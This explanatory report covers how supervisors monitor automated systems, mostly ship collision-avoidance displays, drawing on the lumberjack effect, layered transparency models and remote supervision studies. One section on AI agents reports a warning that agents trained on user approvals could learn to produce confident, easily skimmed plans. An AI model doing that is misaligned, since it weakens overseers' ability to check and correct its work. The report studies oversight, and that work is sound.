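Gilbert and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much seeing the command would help a supervisor. Suppose an automated system is moving a cursor at position y towards a target at position r, and the supervisor wants to know r. If the system's command u is proportional to the remaining distance, then u = K(r − y), where K is a fixed number that describes how strongly the system reacts. A supervisor who can see u can calculate r = y + u/K. Otherwise, the supervisor has to assume that the target is where the cursor is now, which works only if the system is tracking well.

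The estimate is imperfect because the model's controller reacts after a delay of 0.14 seconds. In a simulation, knowing the command still reduced the average error by about 30%, from 0.66 to 0.46. The command helps because it changes before the cursor has moved very far.

A much simplified autopilot shows how this might work at sea. It applies one degree of rudder for every degree between the actual and ordered headings. If the ship is heading due north and the rudder moves 10 degrees to starboard, the ordered heading must be about 010 degrees, and the officer can work this out before the ship begins to turn. But in a strong crosswind, the autopilot might need the same 10 degrees of rudder to keep heading north. An officer who didn't allow for the wind would expect a turn that never came, so the command helps only a person who knows how the system produces it.

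Gilbert and colleagues then tried the idea on ten people aged 20 to 26. Each watched three targets moving apparently at random and a cursor following one of them. The cursor occasionally switched targets, and the participant pressed a key to show which one it was now following. In one condition, participants had only the screen. In a second, they could also see a joystick that moved with the commands, and in a third, they rested a hand on the joystick and felt it move.

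| Access to the command | Time with the correct target selected | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |
| By sight | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
| By touch | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |

Touch gave the best results, but the only statistically significant difference was that participants were more accurate with touch than with sight. The experiment therefore doesn't show that feeling the command is better than having no command. Sight was also at a disadvantage because the participants had practised beforehand with the felt command and with no command, but not with the visible one. With the visible command, they had to divide their attention between the joystick and the screen, and some said that they ignored the joystick or found it distracting. A command drawn next to the cursor might have worked better.

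The "automation" in this experiment was a hidden person with a second joystick, who tracked the targets less accurately when the two joysticks were linked. This should have made the task harder in both conditions that shared the command, so the benefit of touch may be larger than it appears. But each trial lasted only 90 seconds, too short to find out whether a moving joystick would help an officer who had been watching for three hours.

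### Does more automation make recovery worse?

If supervision causes people to lose track of a system, they should find it harder to recover from a failure when the automation does more. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. Wickens, one of the researchers, called this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the higher trees are, the further they fall. Summaries sometimes leave out the improvement in routine performance. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, for example, describes only an overall negative effect on performance.

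The problems were most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. On a ship's bridge, this happens when a system goes beyond calculating the closest point of approach and proposes a turn. A decision support system already does this, even though the officer still makes the decision.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off in a realistic nuclear control room simulator. Eight teams of three experienced operators worked through scenarios with four degrees of automation, using an aid that automated a checklist. In every scenario a valve stuck open. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find that the teams coped worse with more automation. If anything, the teams' measured situation awareness went up. They argued that the lumberjack effect might not extend from simple laboratory tasks to complex work. In a reply to Kaber, they wrote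 that human-factors models had been of little use in predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies.

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the study could not support such a conclusion. They objected that the valve had failed and the automation had not. This objection is fairly weak, because a supervisor at sea also has to notice a jammed rudder or a faulty sensor when the software is working. Their objection to the sample size is much stronger. With eight teams, a comparison between two degrees of automation would reliably reach statistical significance only if the average difference was larger than the typical spread of the differences among teams, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect. They also criticised the use of an unvalidated questionnaire to measure situation awareness, and pointed out that the operators had rated the highly automated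 conditions badly.

Defenders of the lumberjack effect have added that a stuck valve would hardly have surprised the crews after the first scenario. The operators answered the questionnaire at the end of each scenario, when they might already have worked out what was wrong. They also had no other task to attend to. The aid's display may have been unusually transparent, in which case the result would support transparent displays, but nobody tested that.

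The defenders' own evidence is limited. They point to trends in three other studies that Jamieson and Skraaning had cited in support of their own view, but none of the trends was statistically significant. One study had six participants, another had three in each condition, and the largest had 20 air traffic controllers. The objection that eight teams are too few to rule out the effect also applies to using six people to demonstrate it.

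By one count, crews were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness in 58% of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents. This shows that experienced operators do lose track outside the laboratory. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which automation prevented one, so it can't show whether more automation makes losing track more common.

The lumberjack effect is a claim about what is likely, so one negative study doesn't refute it. On balance, the experiments still support it, but a designer can't learn much from them about how large the effect would be in a particular control room. Competing tasks seem to make a considerable difference. Automation can free up time to look around, which may improve awareness at first, but this benefit tends to disappear when people have other work. By that reasoning, an operator ashore who supervises several ships is at greater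 risk of losing track than an officer with one ship and no other duties, provided that the officer stays alert.

### Supervising AI agents

Bainbridge's argument has recently come up again in a debate about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps, such as writing and testing software, and ask a person for approval along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising these agents weakens the attention and skill that supervision requires. The paper reports no new experiment. Its most relevant evidence comes from research on experienced programmers, who tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite reports of "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at what they approve. Their evidence of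 reduced brain connectivity is less relevant, because it comes from people who wrote essays with a chatbot and were not supervising anything. They warn that training agents on users' approvals could teach the agents to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, but they do not show that this has happened. They agree that supervisors need good explanations, but argue that a tired supervisor may not read them critically. They therefore also recommend regular breaks, practice without AI, and deliberately inserted errors to test whether the supervisor is still checking.

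## What can a navigation system show about its decisions?

A collision avoidance system handles far more information than anyone could read from a screen. It might be tracking thirty ships, calculating how close each will come, and comparing dozens of possible turns. Its designers have to decide how much of this the operator should see, and what to show first. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) works through these choices for a ship's radar display. It sorts the information by the steps a system goes through to reach a decision. An older scheme from the US Army Research Laboratory sorts information by what the operator needs to understand.

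### Three levels for the operator

Chen, Procci and colleagues presented the Army scheme in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), while working on robots and unmanned vehicles. The scheme applies the three-part structure of Endsley's situation awareness to information about the system.

- Level 1 is the system's current state, its goals, and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 is the reasoning behind that action, including the constraints that the system took into account.
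- Level 3 is what should happen as a result, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain the forecast is.

Take the northbound ship that has to give way to a ship crossing from starboard. At level 1, its display might show that it is following its route at 12 knots and is about to turn to 030 degrees. At level 2, it might show that the other ship is on a collision course and that a fishing boat limits how far the northbound ship can turn. At level 3, it might show that the other ship should pass about 1.5 miles ahead if it holds its course and speed.

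These levels nearly match the three transparency questions, except that level 1 includes the next action as well as the current one, and level 3 is about consequences. For example, an officer can know which turn is coming without knowing how close it will bring the ship to anything else.

Unlike Endsley, Chen and colleagues do not treat their levels as cumulative, so a display can leave one out. They suggest that the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough when time is short. An officer with a minute to decide could check that a proposed turn leads to a safe passing distance without reading the system's reasons for it.

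One of their projects was a robot that would accompany soldiers on foot and mark its planned routes with icons. A hazard icon might warn that the robot could overheat on rough ground, and a green eye meant that it had a clear line of sight. Another type of icon showed what the robot needed. For example, a blue icon with a phone mast meant that it lacked information about signal strength. A ship's display could use the same idea to mark an area that its radar can't cover, such as the water behind an island.

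Uncertainty is the hardest part of level 3 to display, because people misjudge probabilities. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and pictures instead of percentages alone, such as a wide margin around a projected path. On a radar screen, this could be a band around the planned track that widens with time.

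They also recommend that military displays give the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people tend to take bigger risks when they are thinking about losses. This advice may not suit collision avoidance. "99% likely to pass safely" sounds reassuring, but a ship that accepted those odds at every encounter would probably hit something within a few months.

### Four stages inside the system

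Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. Their model has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. On a conventional bridge, for instance, the radar acquires information and does much of the analysis, the officer selects the turn, and the autopilot carries it out.

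Koen van de Merwe works for DNV, a company that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them. In *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, a talk to a Norwegian human-factors forum, van de Merwe (2023) described using the model in a new way, to ask which information from each stage the supervisor should see rather than which stages to automate. Each stage of a collision avoidance system produces something a designer can show on a screen: detected objects, a picture of the risks, a plan, and the execution of the plan.

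The two schemes sort the northbound ship's information differently.

| What the display shows | Three-level model | Four-stage model |
|---|---|---|
| The radar and the satellite receiver are working | Level 1, current state | Acquiring information |
| The ship to starboard is on a collision course | Level 2, reasoning | Analysing information |
| The system will turn to 030 degrees | Level 1, proposed action | Selecting a decision |
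| The rudder is moving to starboard | Level 1, current state | Carrying out the decision |
| The ships should pass about 1.5 miles apart | Level 3, expected outcome | No stage of its own |

Both schemes separate a decision from the reasons for it. The four-stage model has no special place for forecasts. The closest point of approach is a forecast that the system calculates during analysis, but the expected result of a planned turn could go under either analysis or decision. The model also has no obvious place for goals. If a company has set the system to save fuel, an officer may need to know this to understand why the system chooses a small turn over a large one.

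The larger difference is over level 1, which covers the first and last stages of the four-stage chain. A designer who began with level 1 could show the planned turn and the condition of the sensors together. Van de Merwe and his colleagues began with the decision stage, which let them leave the sensors for later.

### From the bridge to a list of requirements

The researchers first studied how officers avoid collisions now. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that 11 navigators took part in observations and interviews at their workplaces. The researchers also drew on the collision regulations, written procedures, case studies and examples of traffic.

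The team analysed this material by starting from a goal, identifying the decisions it involves, and listing the information each decision requires. For example, an officer who wants to keep a safe distance from other ships has to decide whether a particular ship is a danger, and needs to know its closest point of approach to do so. If software makes that decision, the officer still needs this distance, but also needs to know whether the software has detected the ship and classified it as dangerous. The team therefore did the analysis twice, once for navigators who avoid traffic themselves and once for navigators who supervise a system that does it.

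Some of the second list had to be inferred. Few ships avoid traffic automatically, so the navigators were doing a different job from the one the display was meant for. They could explain how they judge a crossing ship, but they probably had less basis for saying what they would want to know after three quiet hours of watching software do it.

The analysis listed what a supervisor might need, but did not establish how much of it to show at once, or when. Van de Merwe and colleagues expected that showing everything would overload the supervisor, and that showing only one or two items would not adequately explain how the system had reached its decision. They chose to present the information in layers, each corresponding to one stage of the four-stage model.

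To provide realistic traffic for the screen, a navigator with navy certification and five years' experience created 70 situations in a desktop simulator. Ships met head-on, crossed or overtook one another, in open water or near land, and sometimes a buoy or another ship limited the possible turns. Twelve of the situations involved no risk of collision.

Two other navigators then spent a day and a half reviewing the situations. For each one, they said whether there was a risk of collision, what kind, and whether their own ship had to give way. They also rated how realistic, complex and likely each situation was. If their reading differed from what the designer had intended, the group discussed the difference and noted how to improve the design.

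To keep the set manageable, the team allowed a conflict with only one ship at a time. They left out bad weather, technical failures and the risk of running aground. These limits are reasonable for a first experiment, but they exclude faults like the one on the Royal Majesty.

### What each layer adds to the radar picture

Van de Merwe and colleagues illustrate the layers with a head-on encounter. When two power-driven ships meet head-on, the collision regulations require both to turn to starboard so that they pass port side to port side. The display shows the supervised ship in the centre of a radar screen, with tables to the left.

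The decision layer shows only the system's plan. It draws the planned track for the next 18 minutes in three six-minute steps, which covers 3.6 miles at 12 knots. The letters GW beside the ship mean that the plan is to give way. Text at the side gives the ship's current and next actions, including its speed. From this the supervisor can see that the ship is about to turn 12 degrees to starboard. The team proposed this layer as the minimum a supervisor would need.

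An experienced officer might wonder why the turn is so small, since the regulations call for a change of course that other ships can readily notice. The analysis layer may help explain this by colouring two of the surrounding ships. The red one is on a collision course and is the highest risk, because it would pass closer than the system's minimum distance. The orange one isn't on a collision course, but the system has to take it into account during the turn. Short labels give the types of encounter and ship, such as HO for head-on and MV for motor vessel.

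This layer also marks the water that the supervised ship could manoeuvre into during the next six minutes. The tables give more details of the other ships and list the factors the system used to set a safe speed. A supervisor can use this information to judge whether a larger turn was possible, and perhaps to see why the system rejected one.

The input layer marks every ship the system has detected with a green circle and an initial classification, whether or not the ship matters to the decision. This makes omissions easier to spot, because a radar echo without a circle may be a boat the system has missed. The layer also adds the status of the sensors to the tables.

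In a second workshop, two licensed navigators, with five and 19 years' experience, looked at five situations with the layers added. They thought aloud while they worked out what the system was going to do. Van de Merwe and colleagues asked them to concentrate on that rather than on how they would solve the problem themselves, and used their comments to correct and extend the displays. A later experiment with 34 navigators measured the effects on performance.

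The workshop was a sensible way to test whether people could read the display, but a much weaker test of whether they would notice a bad plan. To notice one, they would have had to form their own view of the traffic and compare the plan with it.

### Why show the decision first?

A system acquires information, analyses it, and then makes a decision. Van de Merwe and colleagues present these stages in reverse order. They reason that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and that the planned action shows this most directly. A supervisor who is puzzled by the action can then look at the analysis and, if still puzzled, at the inputs. The researchers leave out the fourth stage, carrying out the decision, because it involves no further information processing.

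This order has practical advantages. A person supervising an uneventful voyage may look at the screen for only a few seconds at a time, and a planned track is quick to read. It is also much easier to ask whether a particular turn is safe than to examine thirty ships and predict how the software will interpret them. But van de Merwe and colleagues call the starting point "plausible" and don't claim to have compared it with any other.

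Someone who has just sat down at the screen may need to see the traffic before the system's planned track, because they can't make much sense of the track without knowing what it is meant to avoid. A supervisor who sees the track first may also look only for reasons to accept it.

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, including van de Merwe, tested a later ship display with layers built from labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators (*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, 2024). The participants preferred the layers that helped them see what would happen next, which fits the idea of putting the plan in front. But the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and the team noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. The preferences also don't establish which display is safest, since people may well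 prefer the one that takes the least effort to use.

Leaving out the fourth stage makes sense if the purpose is to explain the software's reasoning, but a supervisor also has to know whether the ship is carrying out the plan. Seeing a planned turn to starboard would not help if the rudder had jammed, or if the thrusters did not respond, as on the Manawanui. The display should show the ordered and actual rudder angles near the plan, even though they don't explain how the system chose it.

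### A sound decision from a wrong position

The decision-first order depends on the supervisor noticing when something needs a closer look. This works if the plan is visibly odd, but works badly if the system has derived its plan correctly from a false reading, because the plan will then look right.

Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots, and another ship is coming south at the same speed, 6 miles ahead and half a mile to the east. If both hold their courses, they will pass starboard side to starboard side, half a mile apart. But the northbound ship's satellite receiver is giving a position half a mile too far east, perhaps because of interference. The ship's very simple collision avoidance software compares this position with the other ship's position from AIS, a radio system through which ships broadcast their own positions. It therefore calculates that the other ship is dead ahead.

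Turning to starboard is the correct response to a ship dead ahead, so the system plans a 12-degree turn. It calculates that the ships will pass port side to port side, about 0.6 miles apart. But the turn actually takes the northbound ship across the southbound ship's bow, which is much more dangerous than doing nothing. If the southbound ship holds its course, the distance between them will fall to about 0.13 miles (240 metres), about the length of a large cargo ship.

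The decision layer would show a small turn to starboard and the letters GW, as in van de Merwe and colleagues' example. If the supervisor opened the analysis layer, it would show a red ship dead ahead, labelled HO, with a closest point of approach of zero. All of this follows correctly from the false position. The extra layer would probably make the supervisor more confident, because the reasons support the plan. Chen and colleagues' shortcut for urgent situations, which is to show the proposed action and its expected outcome, would fail in the same way, because the software would calculate the outcome from the same false position.

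Even the input layer might not expose the error. A sensor status table can show that a receiver is on and sending data, and this receiver would be doing both. The best clue would be on the radar picture. Radar doesn't use the satellite position, so the other ship's echo would appear about 5 degrees to starboard of the bow. The AIS symbol for the same ship would appear dead ahead, half a mile to the left of its echo. A supervisor who noticed the gap would know that one of the sources was wrong, but they would have to be looking for it, and nothing on the display would prompt them to look.

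Chen and colleagues come closer to a solution in their proposal for a system that would let one person control several unmanned vehicles. They put sensor feeds, weather reports and alerts in level 1, so that the operator could compare a plan with the known state of the system. They also suggested a colour-coded list showing how reliable each input was. An old weather report, for instance, might make some plans based on it useless.

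Two studies support showing operators how reliable a system's inputs are. Rovira and colleagues marked sources of information green, yellow or red according to their reliability. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people who had these markings than among people who had the automated aid without them. In a study of automated air traffic control, Bass and colleagues found that showing the uncertainty in speeds and headings graphically helped more than showing the system's probability estimate and the logic behind it. Neither study was about ships, but both suggest that showing the quality of the inputs can help as much as showing the reasoning, or more.

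A display should open with the decision and show an input beside it whenever a plausible error in that input would change the decision. If the display opened with every sensor reading, the supervisor would have to search through dozens of normal values for the one that mattered. In the head-on example, half a mile makes the difference between a safe turn and a dangerous one, so the planned track should carry a warning that AIS and radar disagree by half a mile. If the other ship were going to pass 5 miles away, the same disagreement could stay in the input layer.

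This rule requires the software to have a second source and to compare the two, which the Royal Majesty's autopilot did not do. If there is no second source, or if both are wrong in the same way, only someone with independent information can detect the error, for example by looking out of the window. In his talk, Van de Merwe leaves open whether the supervisor should have to detect that a system is outside the conditions it was designed for, or whether the system should report it.

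## How do the requirements differ between the two modes?

Van de Merwe and his colleagues designed their layers for a supervisor, who only has to judge whether to stop a manoeuvre. An officer who decides on each turn needs much of the same information but has to choose the manoeuvre. Supervising is not necessarily easier, because the supervisor may be looking at another ship when they need to judge a manoeuvre.

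Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) make a similar distinction for ships that people operate from shore. Their *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* covers 100 studies published between 2015 and March 2025. In remote control, as they describe it, the operator controls the ship in real time. In remote supervision, the operator monitors the ship, and the main decision is whether to take control. A supervisor can err by taking over unnecessarily, failing to take over, or taking over at the wrong moment.

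An operator who has taken control faces a wider range of situations than one who is supervising. The system may have detected a danger and proposed a solution for the operator to approve or reject, or it may have detected the danger without finding a solution. The system may also have missed a danger that the operator noticed or, in the worst case, both may have missed it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that remote control makes greater mental demands, citing a hazard analysis by Cheng and colleagues that found about 51% more scenarios to consider at the decision stage in remote control than in remote supervision. The figure is weak support for this, because a count of scenarios doesn't measure how hard each decision is or how easily a supervisor might miss the only scenario that matters.

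### Eight needs compared

| What the operator needs to know | In the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Current setting | Whether the system is advising or steering | Who or what is steering each ship |
| Next action | The proposed turn, early enough to consider it | The planned turn and its start time, early enough to stop it |
| Reasons | Enough to compare with the officer's own reading of the traffic | A short reason at a glance, and the rest on request |
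| Alternatives | Several manoeuvres, with the result of each | One or two that would still work if the plan is bad |
| Limits and uncertainty | What the calculation assumes and leaves out | An alert when an assumption fails |
| History | Little, after a continuous watch | What has changed since the last look |
| Time left | How much each minute of waiting costs | The same, less the time needed to understand the situation |
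| If nobody responds | The ship holds its course | The ship carries out its plan, or enters a fallback state |

Much of this contrast is inferred, because none of the studies discussed below gave the same displays to people working in both modes and compared the results. The studies examined people using decision support, or the hazards of supervising ships from shore. Endsley and Kiris, and later Kaber and Endsley, compared different degrees of control, but they measured how well people coped, not what each group needed to see. The row on the current setting has the strongest support, from accidents such as Manawanui's. The rows on history and on what happens without a response rest mainly on expert judgement.

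Location also complicates the comparison, because navigators usually work on board and supervisors often work ashore. Zhang and colleagues describe a test in a bridge simulator in which an operator used radar alone and then radar with a narrow-view camera. With the camera, the operator made the more cautious choice of slowing down before turning sharply, and said that a full view from the bridge would have let them assess the situation earlier. Some of what a supervisor ashore seems to need may therefore come from lacking that view, and an officer steering the ship from the same room would need it too.

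### Who is steering, and what comes next

An officer in charge of one ship needs to know whether the system is advising or steering. A label always shown next to the heading is probably enough, as long as it changes with the setting. Someone in charge of several ships can also mix up which setting applies to which ship.

The SAFEMASS study, which DNV (then called DNV GL) carried out for the European Maritime Safety Agency, examined this arrangement. In *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) imagined three identical uncrewed 80-metre cargo ships sailing between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn in Denmark. One bridge operator and one engine operator supervised all three from shore. Experts met for two days to list what could go wrong, and the team arranged the results in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the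 smaller failures that could combine to cause it. The team had no valid data for estimating probabilities, so the study explains how confusion might lead to a collision but doesn't estimate how often it would.

The study calls the mistaken belief behind a mode error "mode confusion". To prevent it, Øie and colleagues recommend always marking which ship is under manual control and strictly limiting how many ships an operator may control manually at once. They also want a clear sign when information from a ship is delayed, because an operator could otherwise read the setting correctly from an outdated picture.

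Øie's (2020) shorter summary of the whole project, also titled *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, describes the opposite danger to Manawanui's. An operator who is confused about the mode, or who distrusts the automation, may override a system that is working properly. For instance, a supervisor might see a ship start to turn, not realise that the turn is planned, and steer it back into danger. The supervisor also needs to know about the turn before it starts, so displaying the setting would not prevent this by itself.

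Operators therefore need to know the system's next action in both modes, but the timing differs. A navigator should get a proposal while there is still a real choice between manoeuvres. A supervisor needs to learn of a plan early enough to stop it, and Øie and colleagues recommend that a system always report its key decisions before carrying them out.

The study was given a definition of autonomy that required the operator to be informed of all the system's decisions at all times. Øie and colleagues took this to mean that the operator should always have access to the information. They pointed out that nobody could follow every decision on three ships, and that officers on ordinary ships don't hear about everything their automation does either. In their design, a large screen shows only the essentials and the operator looks up the rest. It is sensible to show an action if the operator might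 want to prevent it. By that test, the screen would show a turn across another ship's path but not a two-degree correction in open water.

### Reasons, alternatives and uncertainty

The best evidence here on the in-the-loop mode comes from *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, by Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022). They interviewed 19 Swedish navigators who had tried Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring, a system that the marine technology company Wärtsilä was developing. The system proposes a change of course or speed, and its "play ahead" function simulates the manoeuvre on the electronic chart.

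Participants worked in groups, each commanding one of three ships in the same simulated traffic. They sailed through three situations of about 25 minutes each, with the system in some and without it in others, and never met the same situation twice. Afterwards each group discussed the experience for about an hour.

The navigators valued "play ahead" most. It let them see what a manoeuvre would lead to, when they could return to their route, and what they might do in an emergency. They saw it as a more advanced form of the trial manoeuvre function on a ship's radar, and thought it did more for safety than anything else in the system. One navigator was happy to leave the mathematics to the computer and use seamanship to make the decision. This supports showing alternatives to officers who have to choose, especially when they can also test their own ideas.

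The navigators were less satisfied with the reasons. Several called the system a "black box" and wanted to know how it had arrived at its suggestions, though they also worried about having too much to read. When a suggestion matched what they already intended, they welcomed it as confirmation, and some compared the system to a colleague or co-pilot. If it disagreed early in an encounter, they tended to dismiss it, sometimes as dangerous, but they were more tolerant of later disagreement if it had agreed with them at first.

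This suggests that officers most need reasons when the system's proposal differs from their own plan, though Aylward and colleagues do not draw that rule themselves. An officer who already meant to turn 30 degrees to starboard gains little from an explanation of that turn, but if the system proposes slowing down instead, the officer needs to know which factors it used that they had not considered. Zhang and colleagues report a similar finding from a study by Lynch and colleagues, whose participants wanted to know which variables a recommendation was based on and how much weight each one had.

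Agreement also carries a risk, because the officer and the system may be making the same mistake. In the simulator, the system received other ships' positions by AIS and had no radar data. If an officer had also relied on AIS, a matching suggestion would have been poor confirmation. The navigators became more tolerant after early agreement, which could also make them slower to question a bad suggestion later. Showing the source of the information would therefore help even when the officer has no objection to the proposal.

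The system also assumed that other ships would hold their course and speed, so "play ahead" showed only one possible future. The navigators noticed that it considered their own ship's encounters but not what the other ships might have to do to avoid each other. For an officer in the loop, a short statement of the assumption next to the simulated track would be enough, because the officer is watching the traffic and can judge whether the assumption is likely to hold.

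These findings show what navigators liked, but do not establish that they avoided other ships more safely. Seven of the 19 navigators were students. Before the test, 15 were already positive about decision support and the other four were neutral. The test involved only three ships, in calm weather and good visibility. Heavier traffic might have made the navigators value a list of alternatives less, or it might have increased their need for one.

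A supervisor doesn't need a full set of alternatives while the system's plan looks sound. If they decide to intervene, one or two manoeuvres that still work are more useful than ten that would have worked earlier. They also need less explanation while the plan looks sound. A short reason such as "Giving way to the ship ahead" is enough to check a turn at a glance, and the supervisor only needs the calculations if something looks wrong.

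A navigator can use uncertainty presented as a range of possible outcomes, but a supervisor with three ships needs a threshold that triggers a call. A busy supervisor can't be expected to keep checking an assumption, so the software has to check it and raise an alert when it fails. In the SAFEMASS design, the system calls the operator if it can't classify an object with enough confidence, or if a ship that might come too close moves unexpectedly.

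The call also has to include information the operator can use. One SAFEMASS scenario involves software that can't distinguish kayaks from floating timber. If it reports only an "unclassified object", the operator can't tell which it is either. A clear camera image would help, because a person can often recognise a kayak when the software can't. But alerts have a basic limit, which is one of Øie and colleagues' main concerns. If the system misses a small boat and doesn't detect its own error, it will raise no alarm, and a supervisor with three ships may not be looking at the right one.

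### History, time left and silence

An officer who has been on watch for an hour knows that the ship ahead changed course ten minutes ago, but a supervisor ashore who has just begun watching does not. Øie and colleagues compare the supervisor with a captain called to the bridge to help with difficult traffic. The captain can ask the officer what has happened, while the supervisor has only what is on the screens and, if the designers provided them, a log and a playback function.

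The longer a supervisor has been away, the more history they need. SAFEMASS uses four levels of monitoring, adapted from a draft international standard. With full monitoring, the supervisor follows the ship all the time. With discontinuous monitoring, they may look away briefly but stay at or near the controls. At the third level, they are available but may have left the desk, and at the fourth, nobody is monitoring. A supervisor at the first level needs almost no history, while one at the third needs a summary of what changed and what the system has already tried. A record of every radar echo would hinder them, although an investigator would want it later.

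Zhang and colleagues describe a concept in which one operator monitors up to six ships in quiet, open water, inspecting each for about ten minutes every hour. If the operator followed this pattern strictly, each ship would go unwatched for about 50 minutes between inspections. The review also warns that monitoring even one crewless ship is difficult with present displays.

A navigator mainly needs to know how the options get worse with waiting. A supervisor also needs time to reach the controls and work out what is happening, so a warning that gives the navigator plenty of time may come too late for the supervisor. The first part of SAFEMASS considered ships with a crew on board and a bridge that was empty at times. In his summary, Øie recommends adjusting the timing of an alarm to how far the officer is from the bridge. An officer inspecting a tank, for example, could need a much earlier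 warning than one at the radar.

The modes differ most clearly in what the ship does when nobody responds, and neither default is always safe. A ship that waits for approval holds its course, even if that leads to a collision, while one that acts on its own carries out its plan even if the plan is wrong. The ship that acts on its own also needs a fallback other than its plan for when it asks for help and gets no answer.

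Øie recommends that the ship then be able to enter a "minimum risk condition", a fallback state the designers chose in advance. For example, it might move as slowly as possible, hold position, or continue to the next point on the route and stop there. The choice depends on the surroundings, since a stopped ship may be safe in open water but a hazard in a busy channel. A supervisor needs to know which fallback each ship will use and how soon, even for the ships they are neglecting. Øie and colleagues suggest considering whether the rest of the fleet should enter a fallback state while the operator steers one ship by hand.

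### Ten minutes with another ship

A simple encounter shows how quickly these needs change. Own ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship, 4 miles ahead and 0.2 miles to port, is heading south at the same speed. If both hold their courses, they will pass port to port, but uncomfortably close.

To calculate the closest point of approach, put own ship at the origin and measure distances in miles east and north. The other ship's relative position is r = (−0.2, 4). Its relative velocity, which is its velocity minus own ship's, is v = (0, −24) knots. The time to the closest approach is

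t = −(r·v) / |v|² = 96 / 576 hours = 10 minutes

and the distance at that time is |r + vt|, which comes to 0.2 miles.

If own ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at minute 2, when the ships are 3.2 miles apart, the relative velocity changes to about (−6, −22.4) knots. The same formulas give a passing distance of about 1.0 mile. If own ship turns at minute 6 instead, the distance is only 0.6 miles. Each minute of delay reduces the passing distance by about a tenth of a mile. These figures assume that the other ship holds its course and that own ship turns instantly.

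Aylward and colleagues set their decision support system to a minimum passing distance of 0.5 miles. A 30-degree turn still meets that minimum at minute 7, but at minute 8 it gives only 0.4 miles. A real ship takes time to turn, so the true limit would come earlier.

Suppose the system's plan or proposal is to turn at minute 2. The three operators below have the same ship and traffic.

| Minute | Navigator with decision support | Attentive supervisor | Supervisor busy with other ships |
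|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The proposed turn, the alternatives and their results | The planned turn, its start time and a short reason | Nothing, if the system detects no problem |
| 2 | A reminder that the ship is waiting for a decision | Confirmation that the ship is turning | Nothing if the turn starts, an alarm if it doesn't |
| 4 | The updated passing distance | Whether that distance is growing as planned | If there is a problem, what failed and how long is left |
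| 6 | If there has been no turn, a warning that little time remains | If the plan has failed, a manoeuvre that still works | The same manoeuvre, ready to carry out, or the fallback |
| 10 | When it is safe to return to the route | Confirmation that the ship is returning | A short entry in the log |

The navigator should have plenty of time. In the Swedish study, the system looked between 20 and 24 minutes ahead, so with those settings the proposal would be on the screen at minute 0. The navigator can compare a 30-degree turn with a larger one or a reduction in speed, and look out of the window to identify the other ship. But after minute 2, the system has to make it obvious that the ship is still on its old course. A navigator who has only opened the simulation, but thinks they have approved the turn, will pass the other ship at 0.2 miles.

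The attentive supervisor has less to do at first. They check that a turn to starboard makes sense and then watch that it happens. After that, the most useful number is the passing distance compared with the forecast. If the other ship also turned 30 degrees at minute 2, but to its own port side, the two ships would still pass only 0.2 miles apart, even though the plan would look reasonable and own ship would be carrying it out correctly. A display showing the expected 1.0 mile next to the current 0.2 would reveal the problem faster than an explanation of the original decision.

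The busy supervisor needs no information about this ship if everything goes well, which is the point of letting it navigate. If the rudder fails to respond at minute 2, the outcome depends on when the alarm sounds. If it sounds at minute 4 and the supervisor takes two minutes to understand the situation, a successful turn at minute 6 still gives 0.6 miles. If it sounds at minute 6, the same two minutes leave only 0.4 miles. An operator on the hourly schedule could begin with another ship at minute 0 and finish just as these two passed.

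Zhang and colleagues make a related distinction between supervisors who assess incoming information themselves and supervisors who wait for the system to signal that it needs help. The first group can catch a failure that the system has missed, while the second relies on the system to detect its own failure. On-screen detail doesn't help the second group until they look at it.

### One display, two displays or an adaptive one?

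One option is to give operators in both modes the same layered display and let them open as much of it as they need. The symbols stay the same when an operator changes mode, so a supervisor who takes control doesn't have to search for the other ship on an unfamiliar screen. SAFEMASS similarly separates essential information, which is always visible, from details shown on request.

The weakness of layers is that people have to know when to open them, and a supervisor with three ships may not. A navigator has a different problem if the display opens with the system's suggestion. The Swedish navigators were pleased when a suggestion confirmed a view they already held, but navigators who see the suggestion first may never form their own view. It may be better for a navigator's display to show the traffic first and the suggestion a little later.

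Separate displays would let each mode have a display that suits it. They would also make the modes harder to mix up, since a screen for steering would look different from a screen for supervising. The imagined SAFEMASS control centre partly separates them, with workstations that reproduce the instruments of a ship's bridge and a larger screen that gives an overview of all three ships. However, a supervisor who takes over would have to change displays when time was shortest, and would need to stay familiar with a display they seldom used.

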